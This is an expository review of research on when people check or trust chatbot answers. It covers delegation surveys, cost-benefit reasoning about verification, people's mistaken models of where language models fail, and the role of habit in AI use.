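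Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. They explained that they worked back and forth with Claude and validated what it produced, especially when the work was complex or the stakes were high. The delegation figure is rough because 0–20% was the lowest of the five bands offered, so it includes anyone who could delegate nothing. The questionnaire also didn't define "fully delegate", and some people may have taken it to mean no checking while others may have allowed for a quick look.

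The tasks that engineers delegated were already changing. Between February and August 2025, the share of Claude Code records that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

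The staff were right to hand over more and step in less if Claude was making fewer mistakes. But the records would look the same if the staff were becoming complacent. Anthropic did not report how many errors got through, which we would need to know to tell which explanation is correct.

These are also unusually expert users, who can read code and often know what a right answer looks like. They work for the company that sells Claude, and their survey answers were not anonymous. The models they used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a later Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% put it at 60–90%, and 4% thought it could do their whole job. These figures don't necessarily show a big shift, because "handle"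 is a weaker word than "fully delegate" and the respondents were different people.

Workers in general seem to make few changes to AI outputs. According to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, they used 66% of outputs as they were or with minor revisions. This doesn't show that they failed to check the outputs, since someone who carefully checks a good draft will also leave it alone.

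### Why people might follow such a rule

People don't calculate the formula before they use a chatbot, but the rules of thumb they report come close to it. When they ask whether a mistake would matter, they are in effect estimating L. When they prefer answers they can check at a glance or with a test run, they keep c low and d high. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents weighed impact, their own knowledge and plausibility, which together cover nearly all of the formula.

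A general theory in psychology suggests why people might behave this way. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that human thinking makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity. They compare people with other minds that have the same limits, whereas older theories compared them with an ideal reasoner with unlimited capacity. By this standard, a good policy can still lead to occasional mistakes. Someone who checks every answer will catch more errors than someone who checks a few, but will have less time for everything else. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how the burden of routine checking adds up in everyday use.

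A weakness of the theory is that almost any lapse looks reasonable if one assumes that avoiding it would have taken enough effort. A fair test therefore needs a task where researchers can work out the best choice independently. Studies of *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head to save mental work, provide such a task.

In Ngai and Gilbert's *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), people dragged numbered circles across a screen in order and had to remember which ones belonged at a particular edge. They could rely on memory, for 10 points per correct circle, or place the circles near that edge in advance as a reminder, for fewer points. Someone who gets 60% right from memory and 100% right with reminders would earn the same on average either way when circles placed with reminders are worth 6 points each, and would earn more from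 memory when they are worth less.

Studies with this kind of task consistently find that people use reminders too much. People respond to what they stand to gain or lose, as the model in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) predicts, but they also decide partly by how good they think their memory is, and they tend to underrate it. Ngai and Gilbert had some participants predict their score in five practice rounds and then told them how they had done. These participants later made choices closer to the best ones, while predicting without feedback didn't help. Misjudgement doesn't fully explain the overuse, though, because *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes a group who overrated their memory and still set too many reminders. They may have disliked the effort of remembering, which the scoring doesn't include. Applying these findings to chatbots is also a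 large step, because a reminder is almost never wrong.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea on advice that could be wrong. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more and when the AI's explanation was easier to check, so they were evidently choosing when to make the effort. But anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, while checking the answers to most questions people bring to a chatbot takes some knowledge of the subject.

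Research on how people treat each other's claims also supports this view. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, and that these usually run at a low level. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but stay slightly alert for anyone who isn't looking.

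In experiments, people made the effort to doubt statements when it mattered whether they were false, which is a small example of the stakes rule. Earlier studies had seemed to show that people accept whatever they hear. Participants read made-up facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each one was true. As expected, those who were distracted at that moment remembered false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

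Sperber and colleagues also say that whether vigilance about other people's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is, which are the same quantities as c and d. They thought deception was a more serious danger than incompetence, however. A person's hesitation or obvious self-interest can give a listener a reason for doubt, but a chatbot's even tone does not.

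### Guessing the numbers

To follow the cost rule, people have to estimate all four quantities, but small mistakes do little harm. Suppose a wrong tax date would cost Marta fines worth 200 minutes of her time, and she could check the date on the tax office's website in ten minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chatbot gets more than 5% of such dates wrong. If she thinks the figure is 4% and it is really 6%, skipping the check loses her only two minutes on average. If it is really 30%, she loses 50. The view can therefore be right even if people's estimates are fairly imprecise, but not if they make large errors about where models fail, which some researchers think are common.

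People can be far off on p. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and could decline to answer at no cost. They got 33% right without AI and 17% with it available, while their average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

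Money did make the participants more careful. In a second experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, they asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.53 of six questions, compared with 5.27 when nothing was at stake. The cost rule predicts a drop, but for advice this bad it should have been much larger. However, ten cents is very little, and chatbots answer many film questions well. Other models the researchers tried often answered most of these questions correctly. The participants may have applied a reasonable estimate of chatbots' general accuracy to questions chosen to make that estimate wrong.

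Stakes are easier to judge than error rates, but people don't always act on them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answers. People may also not know the stakes. A new shop owner who has never heard of late-payment penalties won't realize that a question about a tax deadline needs care.

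Under the cost rule, a check may not be worthwhile even when a lot is at stake, if d, the chance that it catches a mistake, is low. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time when a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and a mistake loses the tenant 1,000 minutes. The average loss is 100 minutes. If the tenant knows no housing law, spending ten minutes rereading the answer might catch only 5% of mistakes and save five minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. An hour with a housing adviser who catches 90% of mistakes would be worth it, but the adviser could have answered the question in the first place. People who can't judge an answer therefore gain least from quick checks, and they are often the ones who most want help.

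Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, explains that readers test a claim against what they already know, so someone who knows little about the subject has little to check it against. The chatbot's fluent style then makes the claim seem trustworthy whether it is or not. Kubsch thinks readers need to know enough to notice when an answer seems wrong, but don't need to know the right answer already. He therefore expects AI to widen the gap between well-prepared and badly prepared students, much as Huang and colleagues expect it to favour workers who are good at catching errors.

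Some of Anthropic's engineers used Claude mainly outside their own field, where it saved them the most time, while others kept to areas they knew so that they could verify its work. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would have recognised. Several engineers worried that they would lose the ability to spot such flaws if Claude did most of their coding. That would lower d over the years, an effect that someone deciding about a single task has no reason to consider. One engineer sometimes worked without Claude to maintain their skills.

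An answer can also look easier to check than it is. A summary of a forty-page lease takes a minute to read, and any nonsensical sentence will stand out. But if the summary leaves out a clause about repairs, the tenant can find that out only by reading the lease, which the summary was supposed to spare them. Reading a summary can feel like checking it, which may be why some of Ryser and colleagues' careful checkers made an exception for summaries. Links can mislead too, and Biswas and Lin warn that an interface which only signals that an answer has sources may give false reassurance. If a reader expects a quick look to catch 90% of mistakes and it catches only 20%, eight times as many get through as expected.

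## The view that people misjudge where language models fail

Some researchers think people's guesses about where models fail are too inaccurate for the cost rule to work, because people judge models the way they judge other people. An accountant who can explain inheritance tax can almost certainly add up a column of receipts, so a client who hears the explanation can safely hand over the receipts. But a language model may explain the tax correctly and then add up the receipts incorrectly.

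Chatbots are easy to compare to people because they converse in ordinary language. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes people's first attempts to use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Some expected a rigid tool that needed close guidance but ended up treating the agent more "as if it were an administrative assistant". Specialists may make the same comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models in place of human participants that a model may answer like a person on one task but not on a related one.

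### How one answer shapes expectations of the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) presents a way of scoring models based on this idea. The usual test gives every model the same questions and counts the right answers, but users choose their own questions, mostly ones they think the model can answer.

Vafa and colleagues write b(x|f) for a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly. One simple rule is to use the model whenever b(x|f) is above a threshold. The threshold depends on what a mistake would cost, so it might be 0.5 for a quiz and 0.99 for a drug dose. The rule gives each model its own set of questions, and what matters to the user is the share of those questions that it gets right:

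accuracy in use = Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fixed test has the same form, but its mix of questions is the same for every model.

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user sees that the weaker model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, but sees the stronger one solve an advanced problem and assumes it can solve any easier problem. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the scores are as follows.

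| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | right | right |
| Single-variable calculus | wrong | wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | wrong | right |
| Accuracy on a fixed test of all three | 33% | 67% |
| What the user gives it | arithmetic only | all three |
| Accuracy on what the user gives it | 100% | 67% |

The stronger model gets everything right that the weaker one does, and more, but its user receives wrong answers and the other user doesn't.

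To find out how people draw such conclusions, Vafa and colleagues ran a large survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The *human generalization function* is the rule by which people infer from one answer how a model will do on other questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

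In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and showed respondents more of those, collecting 18,972 examples in all. The trained model predicted fairly well whether a person would change their mind, scoring 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. So people's inferences follow patterns and depend on what the questions are about. Wrong answers also changed people's minds more often than right ones. One respondent explained a revised estimate, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

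These habits seem to work better for predicting people than models. In a smaller survey on chemistry and logic questions, respondents saw answers from both people and models without knowing which were which. When they were confident that a person would get the next question right, the person usually did, but their confidence was less reliable for models.

Some of the mistakes would be very strange in a person. Meta's model Llama 2 correctly answered a question about the philosopher Hume's theory of morality, but then failed one about which of two people had done something clearly wrong, a person who stuck a knife in someone's heart or a parent who took away their son's games because he skipped school.

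### Do larger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models, all now obsolete: Alpaca, StripedHyena Nous, Mistral Instruct, three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a user who needs to be only 50% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, one of the smallest models, had the worst (0.466). For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last (0.379) and Alpaca came first (0.392). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

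The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 still had the best score at a threshold of 90%, and the gap at 99% is very small for a test on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The study also used BERT to estimate what respondents would have expected, so no one in it relied on these models for anything.

A bigger problem is that the score doesn't reflect how many questions a model got wrong. At a 99% threshold, it almost equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with 61% for Alpaca. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4 gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca gets 60 wrong. A user who believed wrong answers at these rates would believe about 19 from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca. The result shows that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's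 mistakes than Alpaca's, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have done more harm.

### One ability for everything

People also seem to expect an AI to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the human and AI partners to be about equally good at each topic.

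A third of the participants never learned the real scores. On average they expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, but another person only 0.8 more. The rest saw the real scores after every set and adjusted quickly at first, then hardly at all. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they underestimated the differences. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the rest, much more than they expected this of a person. The first round of feedback led participants paired with a weak AI to lower their estimates for all four topics, even mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low.

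These results partly contradict the idea that people judge an AI as they would a person. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they also lowered their estimate for a human partner, but they lowered their estimate for an AI much less. They also expected the AI to be more uniform than any person they knew. Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, so many participants probably had little experience with language models. People who have since seen chatbots make odd mistakes may expect less uniformity.

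### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to struggle with the same questions as humans. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. Then they gave the problems to ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, and its accuracy was about the same on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

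The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it, on average, about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems, where they would have had least reason to check its answers, and underestimated it on hard ones, where they might not have used it at all. Another group made predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%.

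People also drew different conclusions from mistakes on easy problems than from mistakes on hard ones. This makes sense when judging humans. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 15%. A teacher has an unsigned paper that is equally likely to be from either student. A mistake on an easy problem raises the chance that it is the weak student's from 50% to 91%, while a mistake on a hard problem raises it only to 68%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a mistake on an easy problem was no better a sign of how it would do on the rest than a mistake on a hard one.

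Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers and asked for a new prediction on a different problem. Success raised people's expectations more when the problem they had seen was hard, and failure lowered them more when it was easy. The researchers estimated that predictions differed by about 13 percentage points between people who saw ChatGPT solve the easiest problems and those who saw it solve the hardest, but by only about 5 points when it had failed.

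In a further experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two kinds of problem, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans were better at the easy kind (78% against 66%), and the AI was much better at the hard kind (66% against 23%). After 60 rounds, participants decided which to use for each kind from then on. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% chose it for both kinds and 55% made the best choice, which was a human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% chose it for both kinds and 73% made the best choice. These percentages are rough because the groups had only 59 and 58 people.

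Choosing the AI for everything would have been a fairly small mistake here, producing 66% right answers, compared with 72% for the best combination and about 50% for using humans throughout.

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a real chatbot, Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real cases in which it had misunderstood a question. Some parents saw answers that were useless but understandable, such as telling someone who asked which car seat to buy where in the car to install one. Others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would give, such as advice on brands of baby food. The strange answers reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. When the parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange answers picked the chatbot,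 compared with 49% of the others. Raux said on the podcast Colloquy that Dewey's answers were helpful 95% of the time, so many of these parents were turning down a good source of advice.

### Easy tasks and the jagged frontier

People who expect a model to do better on questions they find easier will often be right, although human difficulty was no guide to where ChatGPT failed in its mathematics results. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied several families of models and found that questions that are easier for people are also easier for models. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments and found that human ratings of difficulty were a better guide to where the models would succeed than the models' own confidence.

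Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which people could safely stop checking for errors, even in larger models with more training in following instructions. A person who never checks easy answers will therefore miss some errors. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, Schellaert argues that asking users to catch the errors won't solve the problem, because they rely on models too much and can't recognise wrong answers at different levels of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues later collected anecdotal examples of similar failures in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have since been replaced as well.

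Researchers call the uneven boundary of what models can do the *jagged frontier*. The name comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released as a working paper in September 2023. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it.

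Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants with and without AI on 18 creative and business tasks related to a new product. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. It required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews. On this task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

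Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the tasks on either side of the frontier as having a "seemingly similar level of difficulty", so the consultants couldn't easily tell where AI would fail. But because the researchers decided who had AI and which task they did, the experiment shows that skilled people can make mistakes by relying on a model, not how often they would have chosen to use it for that task. The researchers also deliberately picked a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary work.

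Newer models' abilities are less uneven in some areas. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* re-examined simple reading puzzles on which people had earlier seemed to beat language models. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 answered all of them correctly, and when people could not reread the text, they did worse than a range of models.

Other gaps were still very wide in the middle of 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 17 kinds of visual task that require looking around an image, such as counting regions. Three people got an average of 96.1% right. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which was very good at reasoning and programming, got 3.5%. Someone who had watched Claude write a complicated program would have had little reason to expect such a low score. Particular examples go out of date quickly, but the evidence that frontiers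 are jagged does not all date from 2023.

### An experiment that found little effect of easy mistakes

If people judge models as they judge people, a model that fails at easy tasks should put them off more than one that fails at hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find this in an experiment with 577 US adults, but largely didn't.

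Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. Depending on the group, the tool got one, three or five diagrams wrong, and its mistakes were in either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. After each bid, a computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price rather than their bid, and used the tool. The others paid nothing and didn't use it.

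Under this method, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 25 cents to someone. They would overpay if they bid 35 cents and the price was 30, and they would miss a bargain if they bid 15 cents and the price was 20. Because real money is at stake, a bid measures reliance and not just trust.

The more mistakes people had seen, the less they bid, with averages of $0.27 after one mistake, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A bid of $0.27 for a chance at $0.50 suggests that a person expects the tool to succeed about 54% of the time, if they ignore effort and risk, which is well below the 90% success rate they had just seen. They may have bid less than that rate would justify because they had to write their own instructions for the tool, while the earlier instructions were provided.

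People bid about the same whether they had seen the tool make mistakes on easy diagrams (an average of $0.23) or hard ones ($0.25), and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.161). The researchers also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to matter more when there were several of them, but found no sign of this.

The researchers had suspected that making mistakes on easy diagrams might put people off about as much as making two more mistakes, all on hard ones. The results were mixed. People who had seen three mistakes on easy diagrams bid about two cents less than those who had seen five on hard ones, but people who had seen one mistake on an easy diagram bid about two cents more than those who had seen three on hard ones.

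This is good evidence against a large effect. The experiment was big enough that it would probably have detected a difference of about 5 cents, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 cents. Dreyfuss and Raux's results would imply a difference of about 2.5 cents, because they found that an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one, and the reward was 50 cents. The two studies' results may therefore be more consistent than their conclusions suggest.

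Some signs of the expected effect also appeared outside the main result. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, people's answers changed less favourably after easy mistakes than after hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy mistakes bid clearly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this group only after looking through the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result. The difference between this group and the others could mean that people who follow news about AI have learned to expect odd mistakes.

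To explain their results, Anthis and colleagues separate two properties of a model's frontier. *Alignment* is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about where it lies. A calculator, unlike a person, is excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet people know what it can do and rely on it without hesitation. A user who knows exactly where a tool fails can work around the failures, even strange ones.

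The frontier was easier to learn in the experiment than it usually is with chatbots, because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity, the mistakes were all at one end, and participants then saw a summary of the tool's results. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing mistakes that have a hidden cause, such as unusual characters in the labels, or no pattern. They expect these to put people off more than mistakes in surprising but obvious places.

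### Is a predictable model better than an accurate one?

If users can't tell where a model will fail, companies might serve them better with a less accurate model whose failures are predictable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, similarly argues that how much people gain from AI depends on whether they can find the tasks it does reliably, as well as on its average quality.

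A less accurate model can save more time if users can predict its mistakes. Suppose a right answer saves ten minutes compared with doing the task without AI. One model is right 90% of the time but could make a mistake on any task. Another is right 80% of the time, but its mistakes all fall on one recognisable kind of task, which users learn to do themselves. The predictable model saves an average of 8 minutes per task. The more accurate one saves 9 minutes, minus a tenth of the time lost to a mistake, so the predictable model saves more if a mistake wastes more than ten minutes.

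For shop names, Marta should therefore choose the more accurate model, and for painkiller doses the more predictable one. But her choice also depends on how accurate the less predictable model is. If it were right 99% of the time, the predictable model would be better only if a mistake were worse than losing 190 minutes. Quick checks also help the more accurate model. If a check takes 30 seconds and catches 90% of mistakes, the model that is right 90% of the time is still better unless a mistake is worse than losing 50 minutes.

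In the calculus example, too, accuracy on the questions people ask leaves out the value of answers to the questions they don't ask. The stronger model's user gets two right answers and one wrong one, while the weaker model's user gets one right answer and has to find the other two elsewhere. The stronger model is the worse choice only if the wrong answer does more harm than the extra right one does good.

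Other evidence is less direct. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI that performed well by itself made teams of humans and AI perform worse, because people couldn't predict its behaviour. *Beyond accuracy*, which tested twelve language models for marking work in medical education, found that most were highly accurate whenever they finished the task. Some finished it perfectly on one attempt and failed completely on another, and this inconsistency determined which models were usable. People can easily see when a model hasn't finished a task, but they may not notice a wrong answer in a fluent paragraph. A real test would give people a choice between a more accurate chatbot and a more predictable one, and none of these studies did that.

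A better AI can also make results worse if people overestimate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it and then reviews the result. The chance that the project succeeds is 1 − e^(−αs − t), where s is the size of the AI, α is how much size helps on this kind of work, and t is the time spent on review. The worker knows s but may be wrong about α, and picks the review time they expect to produce the most successful projects.

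In the table's invented example, setting up a project takes an hour, an hour of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures, and the AI alone succeeds 20% of the time.

| | Time per project | Successful projects in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Worker without AI | 2.1 hours | 12.7 |
| Knows that the AI succeeds 20% of the time | 1.8 hours | 14.2 |
| Thinks that it never succeeds | 2.1 hours | 13.9 |
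| Thinks that it succeeds 50% of the time | 1 hour | 8.0 |

The overconfident worker does no review and would have been better off without AI, while the sceptic loses almost nothing. With a smaller AI that succeeds 5% of the time, a worker who overestimated that rate by the same factor would expect about 15%, still review for most of an hour and complete 12.9 projects. Switching to the larger AI would cut that to 8.0. Qi and Wang prove that a larger AI can reduce output only when people overestimate it by a large enough factor. When they underestimate it, a larger AI still improves results, but more slowly.

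This result is about an imaginary worker and depends on the assumptions. In this example, an AI that actually succeeded at least half the time would need no review, so overestimating it would do no harm. But the example also assumes that a failed project only wastes time, and overconfidence would be more harmful if a failure could hurt someone.

Experience might correct these mistakes, but Qi and Wang doubt that it always will. People use the same model for very different tasks, and new models appear every few months. People also tend to find out whether advice was right only when they follow it, so someone who stops using a model for a task may never learn that it has improved. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) gives slightly more encouraging evidence from a sample of chat transcripts from May 2023 to July 2025. Fluent users questioned answers more critically than novices, who tended to accept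 them passively. But even among the most fluent users, only 59% of the failures showed any sign in the conversation that something had gone wrong.

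## The view that people do not follow their own rules

People can know roughly where a chatbot fails and still not act on that knowledge. Suppose Marta's rule is to look up every date a chatbot gives her. Late one evening, with the chatbot already open and a neatly laid-out answer on the screen, she copies a filing deadline into her calendar without checking it. If a researcher asked about her rule the next morning, she would sincerely describe the same one as before.

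On this view, people's choices in the moment depend mostly on habit, convenience and how polished the answers are, and only weakly on the strategies they describe. If that is right, surveys and interviews are less informative about reliance than they seem, and teaching people better rules won't help much.

### Using AI more often than people say they would

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared what people say they would do with what they do. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 US adults. The studies used 12 kinds of task, each with an easier and a harder version, and even the harder versions take less than five minutes. One task, for instance, was to add two numbers or seven, and another was to name one Olympic medallist or five.

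In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could use a chatbot placed just below the answer box. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A separate group only read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one on their own or with an AI model.

| | Said they would use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easier versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |

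Almost nobody said they would want AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of the people who had to find one used AI. About 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday.

This is a between-subjects design, because one group supplied the preferences and another the behaviour. Yu and colleagues chose it because people who have just said they would do a sum themselves might then do so to be consistent. But it can't show how far any individual departed from their own preference. Imagine 100 people facing one task, of whom 33 say they would use AI and 47 do. This could happen if 14 people who meant to work alone used AI, or if 30 did and 16 who had meant to use AI worked alone. In the first case 14 people acted against their stated preference, and in the second 46 did.

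The researchers also asked people what they would prefer, which may differ from what they expect to do. Someone may prefer to do sums in their head but know they will use whatever is in front of them. "Using AI" meant sending the chatbot at least one message, so it included people who were curious or wanted to check an answer they already had. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference between considering a task in the abstract and doing it with a chatbot on the page. The gap still supports the idea that convenience matters, but it is weaker evidence that people misjudge themselves.

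### Seconds saved and seconds wasted

Yu and colleagues suspected that people use AI for such small tasks because they expect it to save more time than it does. In their second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them. The researchers randomly chose who worked alone and who had to use the chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
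| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well, but with AI they took twice as long as others had predicted. The saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, mostly because they had to write a request. On longer work, AI saved about 89 seconds for a five-sentence product review and 81 seconds for editing a long passage.

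Using AI also made the work feel easier. On a seven-point scale, people who worked alone rated their effort at 2.36, and people with AI rated theirs at 1.74. The drop was smaller than they had expected but real, so someone who spends ten extra seconds to avoid thinking may be getting what they want. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they had chosen to use it and may have been the people who found the task hard. The second study avoided this problem by assigning people at random.

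These results are about wasted time, and wasting ten seconds on a sum is much less serious than accepting a wrong drug dose. In the second study, Yu and colleagues threw out incorrect and low-quality answers before comparing times. These made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI. So the study shows that people hand over tasks when it saves them little time, but it does not show them accepting mistakes.

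In a similar study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the same seven researchers again found that people accurately predicted how long they would take without AI but underestimated their time with it by almost a minute. The sample sizes, the results and some of the tasks differ, so this does not appear to be the same data. But the team recruited on the same platform, used the same model and nearly the same method, and did not explain in either paper how the two samples relate. The study is therefore better treated as a repeat by one team than as independent confirmation. AI made no clear difference to speed on the study's easier tasks, so the evidence that people expect too much of AI is firmer than the evidence that AI slows them down.

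### From one use to the next

The third study looked at habit over a few minutes. Yu and colleagues had some of the 592 participants do two tasks with AI, some do two tasks alone and some fill in a personality questionnaire. All the participants then did two easy tasks and could use AI if they wanted.

People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The second group used AI about as often as people who had filled in the questionnaire, so using AI seems to have made people more likely to choose it again, while working alone didn't make them less likely to.

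When the researchers asked people why they had or hadn't used AI, both groups mostly said that their way was quicker. Others said they used AI "because it was there" or because they were already using the chatbot, answers that fit the idea of habit better. People who had used AI earlier were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, though the people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer.

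Because the researchers assigned the first two tasks at random, this is good evidence that using AI once makes people more likely to use it again soon afterwards, but it can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. The effect may also have causes other than habit. People who had used the chatbot had learned how it worked, and being told to use it may have suggested that the researchers wanted them to keep using it. If the effect carries over to ordinary use, the order of Marta's requests matters, because she asked for shop names first and the chatbot was already open when she needed a tax date.

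### When the work looks finished

How an answer looks may also affect whether people examine it. Anthropic (2026) found signs of this in its *AI Fluency Index*, which analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. The company looked in each conversation for 11 behaviours that it regards as signs of skilled use, such as checking a fact. Claude produced a document, an app, code or similar work in about one in eight conversations. The table compares those conversations with the rest.

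| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a piece of work (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the result over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave more direction but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished. It also offers more innocent explanations. People may check the work outside the chat, by opening an app or showing a draft to a colleague. Accuracy may also matter less when designing a page than when analysing a contract.

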